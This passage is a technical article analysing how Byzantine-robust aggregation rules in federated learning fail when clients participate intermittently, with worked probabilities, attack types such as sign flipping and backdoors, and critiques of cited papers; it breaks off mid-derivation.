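# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning when clients participate intermittently

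## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and robust aggregation

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the model to the owners' machines, or clients, which compute updates on their own data and send back only those updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the text and photos on them are useful for training but often too private to collect.

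Because the data stay on the clients, the server cannot check how a client computed the update it sends. A client is called Byzantine if it may send any update at all, whether through malfunction or malice, and all other clients are honest. A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average of the updates with a calculation that limits how far a minority of Byzantine clients can shift the result. Many such rules have proven guarantees, but most of the proofs assume that every client reports in every round. Real clients miss some rounds, and the guarantees can then stop holding even though most clients in the federation are honest.

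### One round of federated averaging

Let $n$ be the number of clients, $b$ the number of Byzantine clients among them, $s$ the number that report in a given round, and $T$ the number of rounds. In round $t$ the server sends the current model $x_t$, a long list of parameters, to $s$ clients. Each client then takes $K$ local steps. In a step it draws a random batch of its own data, computes the gradient $g$ (the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest) and moves its copy of the model a little the other way, from $x$ to $x - \gamma_c g$, where $\gamma_c$ is a small step size. After $K$ steps the client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update $u_i$. The server averages the updates and applies the result with a step size of its own:

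$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma_s \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} u_i .$$

The local steps reduce communication, which is the limiting resource when clients are phones. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients send a gradient after every step. In federated averaging, the server also weights each client by the number of examples that client holds. Byzantine-robust versions often weight all clients equally, which is sensible because a Byzantine client could claim any number of examples.

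Suppose the model has a single parameter and five clients report. Four honest clients send 0.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whose average is 1.0. The fifth client is Byzantine and wants the model to move by −1. The five numbers must then add up to −5, so it sends −9 and the server computes an average of −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that if the server combines the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make the result equal any vector it likes. Their attacker knows what every other client has sent, a common assumption in this literature. An attacker without that knowledge can't choose the exact result but can still make the average useless by sending a very large value.

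### Five rules on the same five numbers

The coordinate-wise median sorts the $s$ values for each parameter and returns the middle one. It returns 1.1 for the values −9, 0.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and would still return 1.1 if the Byzantine client had sent −9,000,000 instead of −9.

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. Here $f$ is the tolerated number, meaning the number of Byzantine clients among the participants that the operator sets the rule to withstand. With $f = 1$ the server drops −9 and 1.3 and averages the other three, which gives 0.9. An honest value goes out along with the Byzantine one, because the server does not know at which end the trouble lies. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what such protection costs when every client holds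 $m$ examples from one common source. For strongly convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl, no algorithm can bring the error in the parameters below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\frac{f}{s} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\right).$$

The term $1/\sqrt{s}$ reflects the usual benefit of averaging over more clients, and $f/s$ is the error that Byzantine clients add. Trimmed-mean training achieves this rate, and so does training with the median if each client has enough data.

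Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the updates it received instead of a blend. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $s - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. If the score included the distances to all the other updates, two colluding clients could defeat it. One would send a vector so remote that it pulled the overall average far from the honest updates, and the other would send that average, which would have the smallest total squared distance. In the example, Krum scores each value on its two nearest neighbours. The value 1.2 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the outlying honest 0.4 scores 1.13, and −9 scores about 190, so Krum returns 1.2.

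The proof for Krum requires $2f + 2 < s$, because up to $f$ of the $s - f - 2$ neighbours that count towards a score may be Byzantine, and at least one honest neighbour has to remain. For $f = 1$, the minimum is therefore five participants. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) relaxed the condition to $f < s/2$ by counting one more neighbour, in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. On the five numbers, the adapted version returns 1.1.

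The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of plain (not squared) distances to all the updates. On a line it coincides with the ordinary median, so here it is again 1.1. In more dimensions the geometric and coordinate-wise medians can differ. For the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), which lies outside the triangle they form, while the geometric median is the triangle's centre. The geometric median has no closed formula in general. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) computes it with a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates, giving less weight to those farther from the current estimate.

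*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced centred clipping. The server starts from a guess, such as the previous round's aggregate, and measures how far each update lies from it. It shortens every difference longer than a radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then moves the guess by the average of the resulting differences. It can repeat this several times. Starting from 0 with $\tau = 1$, the five numbers give 0.48, then 0.70, then 0.74, before settling at 0.75. The Byzantine client pulls the result at most 0.25 away from 1.0, however large a number it sends. A smaller radius would reduce the pull, until it began to clip honest updates as well. The work per round grows in proportion to the number of participants, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates.

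Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when no client is Byzantine. In a simple example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients take part. In a more realistic test without Byzantine clients, they trained models on handwritten digits with very unequal class sizes: half the data came from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Models trained with median-like rules learned only the two largest of the ten classes.

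### What a robustness guarantee states

To compare the rules one needs a common measure. The usual one now is the criterion that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced for full participation and that Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, applied to the participants of a single round. An aggregation rule $A$ is $(s, f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $u_1, \dots, u_s$ and any subset $S$ of $s - f$ of them,

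$$\left\| A(u_1,\dots,u_s) - \bar u_S \right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\| u_i - \bar u_S \right\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the average of the vectors in $S$. On the left stands the squared error of the rule as an estimate of the honest average. On the right stands the variance of the honest updates, multiplied by a constant $\kappa$. The inequality must hold for every subset of that size because the server does not know which one is honest. If the honest clients agree closely, the error must be small; if they disagree, the definition allows the rule to err in proportion.

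In the example, the honest variance is 0.125. The adapted Krum has a proven $\kappa$ of 8 for five participants and $f = 1$, so its squared error can be at most 1. Its actual squared error is only 0.01, because the guarantee has to cover the worst attack and sending −9 is a crude one. When $f$ is 1 or more, the plain mean does not satisfy the inequality for any $\kappa$. Centred clipping with a fixed radius doesn't either, because if the four honest clients all sent exactly 1.0, the right-hand side would be zero, but the fifth could still move the result by a quarter of $\tau$.

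*Fixing by Mixing* proves that $f$ must be less than $s/2$. Suppose $s - f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. The zeros form a subset of size $s - f$ with no variance, so the rule must return 0. If $f$ were at least $s/2$, there would also be $s - f$ clients that all sent 1, so the rule would have to return 1 as well, which is a contradiction. When the two groups are the same size, a server that sees only the values they send cannot tell which group is honest.

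The same example with zeros and ones shows that, even when $f < s/2$, no rule can have a $\kappa$ smaller than $f/(s-2f)$. This lower bound rises steeply as $f$ approaches $s/2$, and the proven constants rise with it.

| Rule | Result on the five numbers | Proven $\kappa$ | $s=20$, $f=2$ | $s=20$, $f=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | $\frac{6f}{s-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{s-2f}\right)$ | 0.84 | 36 |
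| Krum (adapted) | 1.1 | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{s-2f}\right)$ | 6.75 | 18 |
| Median and geometric median | 1.1 | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{s-2f}\right)^2$ | 5.06 | 36 |
| Floor for any rule | | $\frac{f}{s-2f}$ | 0.125 | 2 |

The formulas come from Allouah and colleagues (2023) and are upper bounds, so ranking the rules by them alone would be unreliable. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the smallest constant for which the inequality holds and show that some earlier analyses thought to be tight were loose. They lower Krum's factor of 6 to about 5.83, and for five participants with $f = 1$ their results place Krum's true constant between 1 and 7.8. They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ updates with the best scores, is robust. Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum despite the lack of a proof. With $m = 4$,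 it averages only the four honest numbers in the example and returns 1.0.

### Why honest clients disagree

The guarantee scales with the variance of the honest updates, so the sources of that variance matter. The model's average error on honest client $i$'s data is $F_i$, and the average of the $F_i$ over the set $H$ of honest clients is $F$. The goal of training is to reduce $F$.

Gradient noise, $\sigma^2$, arises because a client computes its gradient on a random batch $\xi$ and not on all its data. It is the bound in

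$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \nabla \ell(x,\xi) - \nabla F_i(x) \right\|^2 \le \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every honest client } i,$$

where $\ell(x,\xi)$ is the error of model $x$ on the batch. Heterogeneity, $\zeta^2$, arises because clients hold different data. It bounds the average squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the honest average:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\left\| \nabla F_i(x) - \nabla F(x) \right\|^2 \le \zeta^2 .$$

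A client can reduce its noise by using larger batches or by averaging its gradients over several rounds (client momentum). Neither method reduces heterogeneity, because a person who writes in Welsh will keep producing gradients unlike those of a person who writes in English. For clients that all take part in every round and compute exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that robust training reaches a model whose squared gradient norm $\|\nabla F\|^2$ is at most $4\kappa\zeta^2$ plus a term that vanishes as $T$ grows. A perfectly trained model would have gradient zero. More rounds do not remove the $4\kappa\zeta^2$, which comes from heterogeneity, and some error of this kind is unavoidable because a Byzantine client can always pose as an honest one with unusual data.

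### Who takes part in a round

A client may miss a round because the server did not select it or because it was unavailable, and the mathematics differs between the two cases. Allouah and colleagues (2024) assume server sampling, in which the server draws a fixed number $s$ of the $n$ clients uniformly at random in each round. Every client then has the same participation probability, $\pi = s/n$, and the size of the round is known in advance.

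Under independent availability, each client is present with probability $\pi$ regardless of the others. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) uses this model, with the server tossing a weighted coin for each client. The number of participants therefore varies between rounds. With 100 clients and $\pi = 0.1$, a round has 10 participants on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so a value of $f$ suited to a round of 14 may be half or more of the participants in a round of 7.

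Neither model describes phones very well. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only when charged, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and only in a few rounds a day. Some clients are then more likely to participate than others, and groups of clients tend to be absent together. For example, phones of American English speakers will probably be plugged in at different times from those of British English speakers, so the data behind the updates change with the hour. McMahan and colleagues listed this correlation between clients' data and their availability among the practical issues that a deployed system must address, along with clients that send corrupted updates, but considered both outside the scope of their experiments.

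The scale of the federation also matters. A cross-device federation may have millions of clients, each with little data. Any one device may participate only rarely, so the recurring difficulty is that the server has little history for it. In a cross-silo federation, a handful of institutions, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. Each has far more data and usually a stable identity, and most can take part in most rounds, so people notice when one is absent. But because the rounds are small, one missing honest hospital can change the balance between honest and Byzantine clients.

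### The attacks

Attackers have subtler options than sending −9. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2023) separates untargeted attacks, meant to make the model worse in general, from targeted ones, meant to make it answer chosen inputs wrongly. The attacker may corrupt a client's training data, for example by relabelling every apple as a banana, or tamper with the update directly.

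Sign flipping is one of the simplest untargeted attacks. The Byzantine client computes an honest update and sends its negative, sometimes enlarged. Inner-product manipulation refines this by having the Byzantine clients send a negative multiple of the honest average. They choose the multiple so that no single vector looks extreme, but the aggregate has a negative inner product with the direction of improvement and so points away from it.

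In the ALIE ("a little is enough") attack, the Byzantine clients all send the honest average shifted slightly in a harmful direction, by an amount small enough to pass as normal variation among honest updates. In the running example, a Byzantine client that sent 0.65 would be closer to the honest average than the honest client that sent 0.4. One such shift does little harm, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the attackers can repeat it in the same direction every round, so the small errors add up.

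In a mimicry attack, the Byzantine clients copy one honest client's update, so that client's data count several times without anyone sending an unusual update. If the fifth client in the example copied the honest 1.3, Krum would select 1.3 instead of 1.2, because an update with an exact duplicate has a neighbour at distance zero. The damage grows with heterogeneity, since copying one client matters only if that client differs from the rest.

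A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the attacker trains the model to respond in a chosen way whenever the input contains a particular feature, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. Accuracy on clean data barely changes, so a backdoor is hard to notice by testing.

### The assumption about participants

Every guarantee above concerns the $s$ vectors that the server aggregates, and the definition of $(s, f, \kappa)$-robustness does not refer to the $n$ clients of the federation. When every client reports, $s$ equals $n$, and it is enough to know that Byzantine clients are a minority overall. Blanchard and colleagues assumed such synchronous rounds, in which the server replaces a missing Byzantine update with a vector of zeros. If an operator did the same for honest phones that were offline, the zeros would have to count towards $f$, and a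 round with most phones absent would contribute almost nothing to training.

The alternative is to aggregate only the updates that arrive. The number of Byzantine clients among the participants must then not exceed $f$ in any of the $T$ rounds. A round that breaks this condition is an exposed round. If Byzantine clients also outnumber the honest ones in it, it is a Byzantine-majority round, which a random draw can produce even from a mostly honest population. The aggregation rules rely on the majority of updates, which the attacker controls in such a round. For example, if three of five participants are Byzantine and all send −9, while the honest clients send 1.1 and 1.2, the median is −9. Krum also returns −9, because the three identical updates are one another's nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ returns about −5.6.

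## How often chance gives Byzantine clients too large a share of a round

The probability that a random draw gives Byzantine clients a majority depends on their share of the whole federation, $\beta = b/n$, and on the number of clients in each round. The calculations below assume that all clients are equally likely to take part. In real federations this is often not true, which usually makes a Byzantine majority more likely.

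### Counting the Byzantine participants

Let $B$ be the number of Byzantine clients among the participants. When the server draws exactly $s$ of the $n$ clients at random, every set of $s$ clients is equally likely. A round with $j$ Byzantine clients combines one of $\binom{b}{j}$ possible choices of Byzantine clients with one of $\binom{n-b}{s-j}$ choices of honest ones, so

$$P(B=j) = \frac{\binom{b}{j}\binom{n-b}{s-j}}{\binom{n}{s}} .$$

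This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the number of hearts in a hand of cards. The Byzantine share of a round, $B/s$, equals $\beta$ on average, whatever the size of the round. Its variance does depend on the size:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{B}{s}\right) = \frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{s}\cdot\frac{n-s}{n-1} .$$

When the federation is much larger than the round, the second factor is close to 1 and the variance is about $\beta(1-\beta)/s$. With $\beta = 20\%$, the Byzantine share of a round of 5 then has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so a share of one half is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. In a round of 50, the standard deviation is under 6 points, and one half is more than five standard deviations above the average.

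Since $B$ cannot exceed $b$, a round with more than $2b$ participants always has an honest majority. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* that the only earlier analysis of partial participation they knew of made a similar assumption, that each round has at least three times as many participants as there are Byzantine clients in total. Under that assumption, every round needs at least 15 participants if 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine, and at least 300,000 if 10% of a million phones are.

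Under independent availability the number of participants is random too. If $H$ is the number of honest participants, then $B$ and $H$ are independent and both binomial:

$$P(B=j) = \binom{b}{j}\pi^j(1-\pi)^{b-j}, \qquad P(H=h) = \binom{n-b}{h}\pi^h(1-\pi)^{n-b-h} .$$

Among rounds with $s$ participants, $B$ again follows the hypergeometric distribution. Independent availability is therefore equivalent to a mixture of fixed-size rounds, and the small rounds account for most of the cases in which Byzantine clients have too large a share.

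### Twenty-five clients, five of them Byzantine

Otsuka and colleagues ran experiments with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and a participation probability of 0.1. An average round has 2.5 participants. A Byzantine majority arises when $B$ exceeds $H$:

$$P(B>H) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} P(B=j)\,P(H<j) .$$

The largest term is $j=1$, where one Byzantine client and no honest clients take part. Exactly one Byzantine client takes part with probability 0.328 and all 20 honest clients are absent with probability 0.122, which gives 0.040. Two Byzantine clients with at most one honest client add 0.029, and three with at most two add 0.005. In total, about 7.4% of rounds have a Byzantine majority.

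Sorting the same rounds by size shows where the risk comes from.

| Participants | Share of all rounds | Byzantine majority, given this size | At least half Byzantine, given this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | – | – |
| 1 | 19.9% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 6 or more | 3.3% | 0.7% | 5.4% |

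In more than half of the rounds with a Byzantine majority, one Byzantine client reports alone. No aggregation rule can help in these rounds, since there is no other update to compare with.

The last column matters because robustness guarantees require $f < s/2$. Even if the operator sets $f$ to the largest permitted value in every round, the guarantees don't hold when half or more of the participants are Byzantine. This happens in 18.5% of all rounds, two and a half times as often as a strict Byzantine majority. More than half of all rounds have at most two participants, too few to tolerate even one Byzantine client. The original proof for Krum requires at least five participants for $f=1$, and fewer than one round in ten has that many.

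### Many rounds

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. If each round is exposed with probability $P$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one exposed round in $T$ is

$$1-(1-P)^T .$$

With $P = 0.074$ for a strict majority, the chance that Byzantine clients have held a majority in at least one round is about 50% after nine rounds, 90% after 30 and 99% after 60. A much smaller $P$ only delays this. The chance reaches 95% after about $3/P$ rounds, so a risk of one in a thousand per round becomes near-certain after a few thousand rounds.

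The expected number of exposed rounds, $PT$, is often more informative than the probability of at least one, because that probability is close to 1 in a long enough training run whether one round in 14 is exposed or one in 10,000. $PT$ also remains correct when rounds depend on one another, as long as each has the same $P$. If the same clients tend to be online together, exposed rounds will cluster, and the formula for the probability of at least one will be inaccurate.

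The experiments of Otsuka and colleagues agree with the calculation at $\pi = 0.1$. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with centred clipping as the aggregation rule. Both standard methods they tested, one with client momentum and one without, had a Byzantine-majority round in the first epoch and collapsed. Their result at $\pi = 0.5$, from an experiment on handwritten digits, is harder to explain. They report the first majority round in the third epoch, which is within the first 90 rounds because their ten epochs comprised 300. But with half of the clients present, the chance of a strict Byzantine majority is only 0.046% per round. The probability of at least one such round in the first 90 is about 4%, or 17% if ties count as well. Either the draw was unlucky or they used "majority" in a looser sense, so their result is weak evidence of how common such rounds are when participation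 is high.

### A general formula, and a simulation that needs correcting

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, combine these steps in one expression. They have in mind networks that include satellites, where clients come in and out of view. Let $\theta$ be the Byzantine share at which a rule's guarantee fails. The probability that a non-empty round is exposed is then

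$$P_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{n}{s}\pi^s(1-\pi)^{n-s}}{1-(1-\pi)^n} \sum_{j=\lceil \theta s\rceil}^{\min(s,b)} \frac{\binom{b}{j}\binom{n-b}{s-j}}{\binom{n}{s}} .$$

The outer sum runs over the possible sizes of the round, and the inner sum adds the compositions with too many Byzantine clients. Dividing by $1-(1-\pi)^n$ excludes empty rounds, which have no Byzantine share. For the federation of 25 with $\theta = 1/2$, the formula gives 20.0%, which is the 18.5% found above expressed as a share of non-empty rounds.

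Exposure can decrease as participation falls. The paper's main example has 200 clients, 15% of them Byzantine, and a threshold of 0.33. A lone participant is Byzantine with probability 15%. In rounds of two and three, one Byzantine client is still enough to cross the threshold, and the probability of having at least one rises to 28% and 39%. A round of four needs two Byzantine clients to cross it, so the probability drops to 11%. As $\pi$ approaches zero, nearly every non-empty round has a single participant, so exposure approaches 15%. Under the formula, exposure peaks at about 24% when an average round has two or three participants.

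Maric and Abbas checked the formula against 50,000 simulated rounds for participation probabilities from 0.02 to 0.5, and report that the simulations agree with it. At $\pi = 0.02$, with four participants on average, they report an exposure of just over 21%, which recomputing the formula confirms.

The paper's second simulation is less reliable. It trains a model for 300 rounds with the coordinate-wise median while the Byzantine clients flip the signs of their updates. The squared error of the parameters falls below $10^{-3}$ with $\pi = 0.3$ but stays near $10^{-2}$ with $\pi = 0.03$. The paper attributes the larger error to exposed rounds, at a rate of about 21%, but that is the rate for $\pi = 0.02$, and the formula gives 16% for $\pi = 0.03$. The paper also uses the wrong threshold. The median's guarantee fails at one half, not 0.33, and with the correct threshold only about 5% of rounds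 are exposed.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of Byzantine clients from ordinary sampling noise. A round has about 60 participants at $\pi = 0.3$ and about 6 at $\pi = 0.03$. Even if every client is honest, an estimate from a tenth as many updates has roughly ten times the variance, so sampling noise could account for much of the gap. A run at $\pi = 0.03$ without Byzantine clients would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports none. The paper also contains leftover drafting marks and gives the wrong co-authors for the work of Malinovsky and colleagues, so its other references need checking. These problems do not affect the formula, which follows from counting.

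### An exposed round is not yet a damaged model

The guarantee does not apply in an exposed round, but the model is not necessarily ruined. As Maric and Abbas point out, the outcome also depends on the attack, the aggregation rule, the spread of the honest updates and the state of the model. A faulty client may happen to send a harmless update, and an attacker may not know that it holds the majority in a given round.

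The harm done by rounds with a Byzantine majority depends mostly on the size of the updates. Suppose the federation of 25 clients at $\pi = 0.1$ trains a one-parameter model using the median, every honest client sends +1, and every Byzantine client flips the sign and sends −1. About 74% of rounds have an honest majority and move the parameter by +1. The 7.4% with a Byzantine majority move it by −1, and ties and empty rounds leave it in place. The average movement is +0.67 per round, so training is slower but still goes in the right direction. If the Byzantine clients send −9,000,000 instead, the first round in which they have a majority erases all progress, and no realistic number of honest rounds can undo the damage.

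This explains how Malinovsky and colleagues can warn that one round may destroy the whole training, while the sign-flipping attack in Maric and Abbas's simulation only raised the error. The values of $\beta$, $\pi$ and $n$ determine how often rounds are exposed, but an operator can still limit how far any one round moves the model.

### Are real Byzantine shares large enough to matter?

The examples so far assume that 15% or 20% of clients are Byzantine. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which has two co-authors from Google, argues that such shares are unrealistic in deployed systems. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients. Buying devices would cost about $25 each, and the attacker would also have to gain full control of them, avoid malware detection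 and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do that could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control 10% or more of the clients, but could probably control the server as well, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

They propose much lower limits, based on earlier surveys and discussions with practitioners. An attacker who only corrupts the training data on a device might reach 0.1% of clients. One who takes over the device and writes the updates directly might reach 0.01%, which for Gboard would still be 100,000 phones. The attack and defence papers they reviewed had assumed 20% to 50%, usually in federations of 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round. *BadSampler* (2024), a later paper on poisoning, adopted the lower ranges in its experiments.

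At these shares, it is practically impossible for Byzantine clients to make up half of a round by chance. With $\beta = 0.1\%$ and 50 participants, the probability that at least half are Byzantine is about $\binom{50}{25}\times 0.001^{25}$, or $10^{-61}$. Over a billion rounds, the probability of this happening even once is still about $10^{-52}$. The table gives the single-round probability for other shares and round sizes, assuming the federation is much larger than the round.

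| Byzantine share $\beta$ | $s=10$ | $s=20$ | $s=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.033 | 0.0026 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 10% | 0.0016 | $7\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-12}$ |
| 1% | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ | $1\times10^{-36}$ |
| 0.1% | $3\times10^{-13}$ | $2\times10^{-25}$ | $1\times10^{-61}$ |

Over 1,000 rounds of 10 participants, with 10% of clients Byzantine, the chance of at least one exposed round is 81%. With 20% Byzantine and rounds of 50, it is only 0.2%. A chance majority is therefore likely only when rounds are small, even if the Byzantine share is large. The table assumes that the operator sets $f$ as high as the theory permits. An operator may prefer a lower value because the error bound worsens as $f$ rises, but a lower value can expose many more rounds. With $\beta = 20\%$ and 50 participants, setting $f$ to 10, the expected number of Byzantine participants, leaves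 about 42% of rounds exposed. Allouah and colleagues have calculated how large a round must be for a given $f$.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments support their argument for robust rules. The experiments simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round. At the shares of Byzantine clients they consider practical, no attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained with Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm bounding by more than about 1 percentage point. (Norm bounding shortens any update above a set length and then takes the plain average.) They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients Byzantine. These attacks did not affect accuracy with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and reduced it by less than 5% with norm bounding.

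Their claim that even the plain average is highly robust in practice is weaker. They measure an attack by the model's highest accuracy at any point in training, so a model that reaches 82% and collapses when the server first draws a compromised client still scores 82%. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and 50 clients participate in each round, the server draws a compromised client about once in 200 rounds, so the model has plenty of time to reach high accuracy first. The paper's reported losses also differ between sections. When 0.01% of clients directly manipulate their updates on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the introduction reports a fall of 10 points and the evaluation section reports about 2.

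They also found that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on attacks against robust rules, and explained this by noting that the expected share of compromised clients stays the same. However, the variance of that share changes with the number of clients. They ran this test with 1% of clients compromised, and at that level the probability of a Byzantine majority is below $10^{-19}$ even in a round of 25, so there was no effect to find. The result does not apply to a federation with 20% of clients compromised.

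### Where large shares can arise

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of malicious client by how the attacker obtains them. Compromised clients are real devices that an attacker has taken over, and they make up less than 1% of clients in well-protected applications such as Gboard or Apple's Siri. Fake clients are created by the attacker, who can run many emulated phones on one machine. They can exceed 10% where accounts are easy to open or where the application runs on insecure third-party software. The paper gives the example of a federation of social-media users, since social networks already have many fake accounts.

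Fake clients have no real data, which limits the attacks open to them. In one simple attack, called MPAF, the attacker picks a useless random model $x'$ and has every fake client send $\lambda(x' - x_t)$, a large step from the current model $x_t$ towards $x'$. The attack requires no knowledge of the honest clients. Mozaffari and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the attacker takes over a few real devices, trains a generative model on their data and uses the synthetic data it produces to make the updates of many fake clients more effective. They consider the hybrid plausible for cameras and wi-fi routers, because criminals already sell access to networks of hijacked devices.

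*XFED* (2026) agrees that fake clients are cheap, but notes that a server can keep many of them out by verifying its clients. It also questions whether attackers could coordinate compromised clients across institutions, because a central command server would be a single point of failure, and it studies attacks by clients that do not communicate with one another. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider long-term control of a bank's or hospital's updates unlikely in practice, because such institutions are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. They also assume that federations of such institutions have at most 100 members, that all members report in every round and that none drops out.

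If that last assumption holds, chance plays no part. If it fails, a federation of institutions is more vulnerable than one of phones because it has fewer clients. Suppose ten hospitals train a model and two of them send bad updates. If each hospital is present in 80% of rounds, at least half of the participants are Byzantine in about one round in 1,200. If each is present in only half the rounds, this happens in 5.4% of rounds. The arguments about cost and contracts apply only to attackers, but the two hospitals may simply have a software error or mislabelled scans.

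Byzantine majorities that arise by chance are therefore a real concern when rounds have at most a few dozen participants, both in open federations that cannot verify their clients and in small groups with irregular attendance. They are not a concern for a well-protected phone application with hundreds of participants per round, at least while all clients are equally likely to take part.

### Attacks that need no majority

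Some attacks work even when Byzantine clients are a minority in every round, so low exposure does not make a federation safe. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) tested an attack called Faker on defences that judge updates by their similarity to others. One malicious client in a federation of 100 was enough to weaken them.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports larger experiments, with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so $\beta$ was about 17%. The server drew 10% of the clients in each round. If the draw covers both genuine and fake clients, a round has 144 participants, of which 24 are fake on average, and the chance that half of them are fake is below $10^{-19}$. A Byzantine majority therefore cannot explain the attack's success. It raised the test error by between 16 and 91 percentage points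 across five datasets and nine training methods, without knowledge of the defence or of the genuine clients' data. With $f$ set near 24, however, the number of fake clients would have exceeded $f$ in almost half of the rounds, so some of the damage may have come from setting $f$ too low.

Backdoors depend even less on a majority. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A semantic backdoor affects inputs that already have some unusual property, such as cars photographed in front of a striped background. An artificial backdoor needs a trigger that the attacker adds to the input. An attacker who wants to degrade the model on all inputs has to overcome the honest clients, whose updates move the model back towards correct answers in every round. But few honest clients hold pictures of cars in front of stripes, and none hold pictures with the attacker's trigger, so their updates do little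 to correct the model's errors on such inputs.

A robustness guarantee limits the size of the aggregate's error but not its direction, so it does not close this gap. An attacker can use the permitted error to push the model toward the backdoor round after round.

A backdoor's success therefore depends on how often Byzantine clients take part at all, which is $\beta s T$ times on average. With $\beta = 0.1\%$, 50 participants and 5,000 rounds, they send an average of 250 poisoned updates in a training run where a chance majority is almost impossible. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, so their reassuring results do not cover backdoors.

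## How many clients a round needs

A server can often choose how many clients to draw in each round, though it cannot change the share of Byzantine clients in its federation. In 2024, Allouah and colleagues calculated the minimum number of clients to draw for an algorithm they call FedRo (federated robust averaging).

FedRo is federated averaging over $s$ uniformly drawn clients, with an $(s, f, \kappa)$-robust rule $A$ in place of the mean:

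$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma_s \, A(u_1, \dots, u_s) .$$

The algorithm outputs one of the $T$ models from the run, picked at random. This suits the proof, which bounds the average squared gradient over all rounds. In practice an operator would keep the last or the best model.

The guarantee requires that none of the $T$ rounds is exposed. The case $s=1$ shows how demanding this is. With a single participant $f$ has to be 0, and training survives only if every client drawn is honest, which has probability

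$$\left(1 - \frac{b}{n}\right)^{T} .$$

If 10% of clients are Byzantine, the probability of surviving 500 rounds is about $10^{-23}$. Even if only one client in 1,000 is Byzantine, the probability is 61%. It reaches 99% only if no more than about one client in 50,000 is Byzantine.

### From one round to a whole training run

For larger rounds, the calculation starts with the chance that a single round goes wrong. Write $\beta = b/n$ for the Byzantine share of the federation and $\alpha$ for some larger share. Suppose first that the federation is so large that each participant is Byzantine with probability $\beta$, independently of the others. Whenever the number of Byzantine participants $B$ is at least $\alpha s$, the quantity $e^{\lambda B}$ is at least $e^{\lambda\alpha s}$, for any $\lambda > 0$. Therefore

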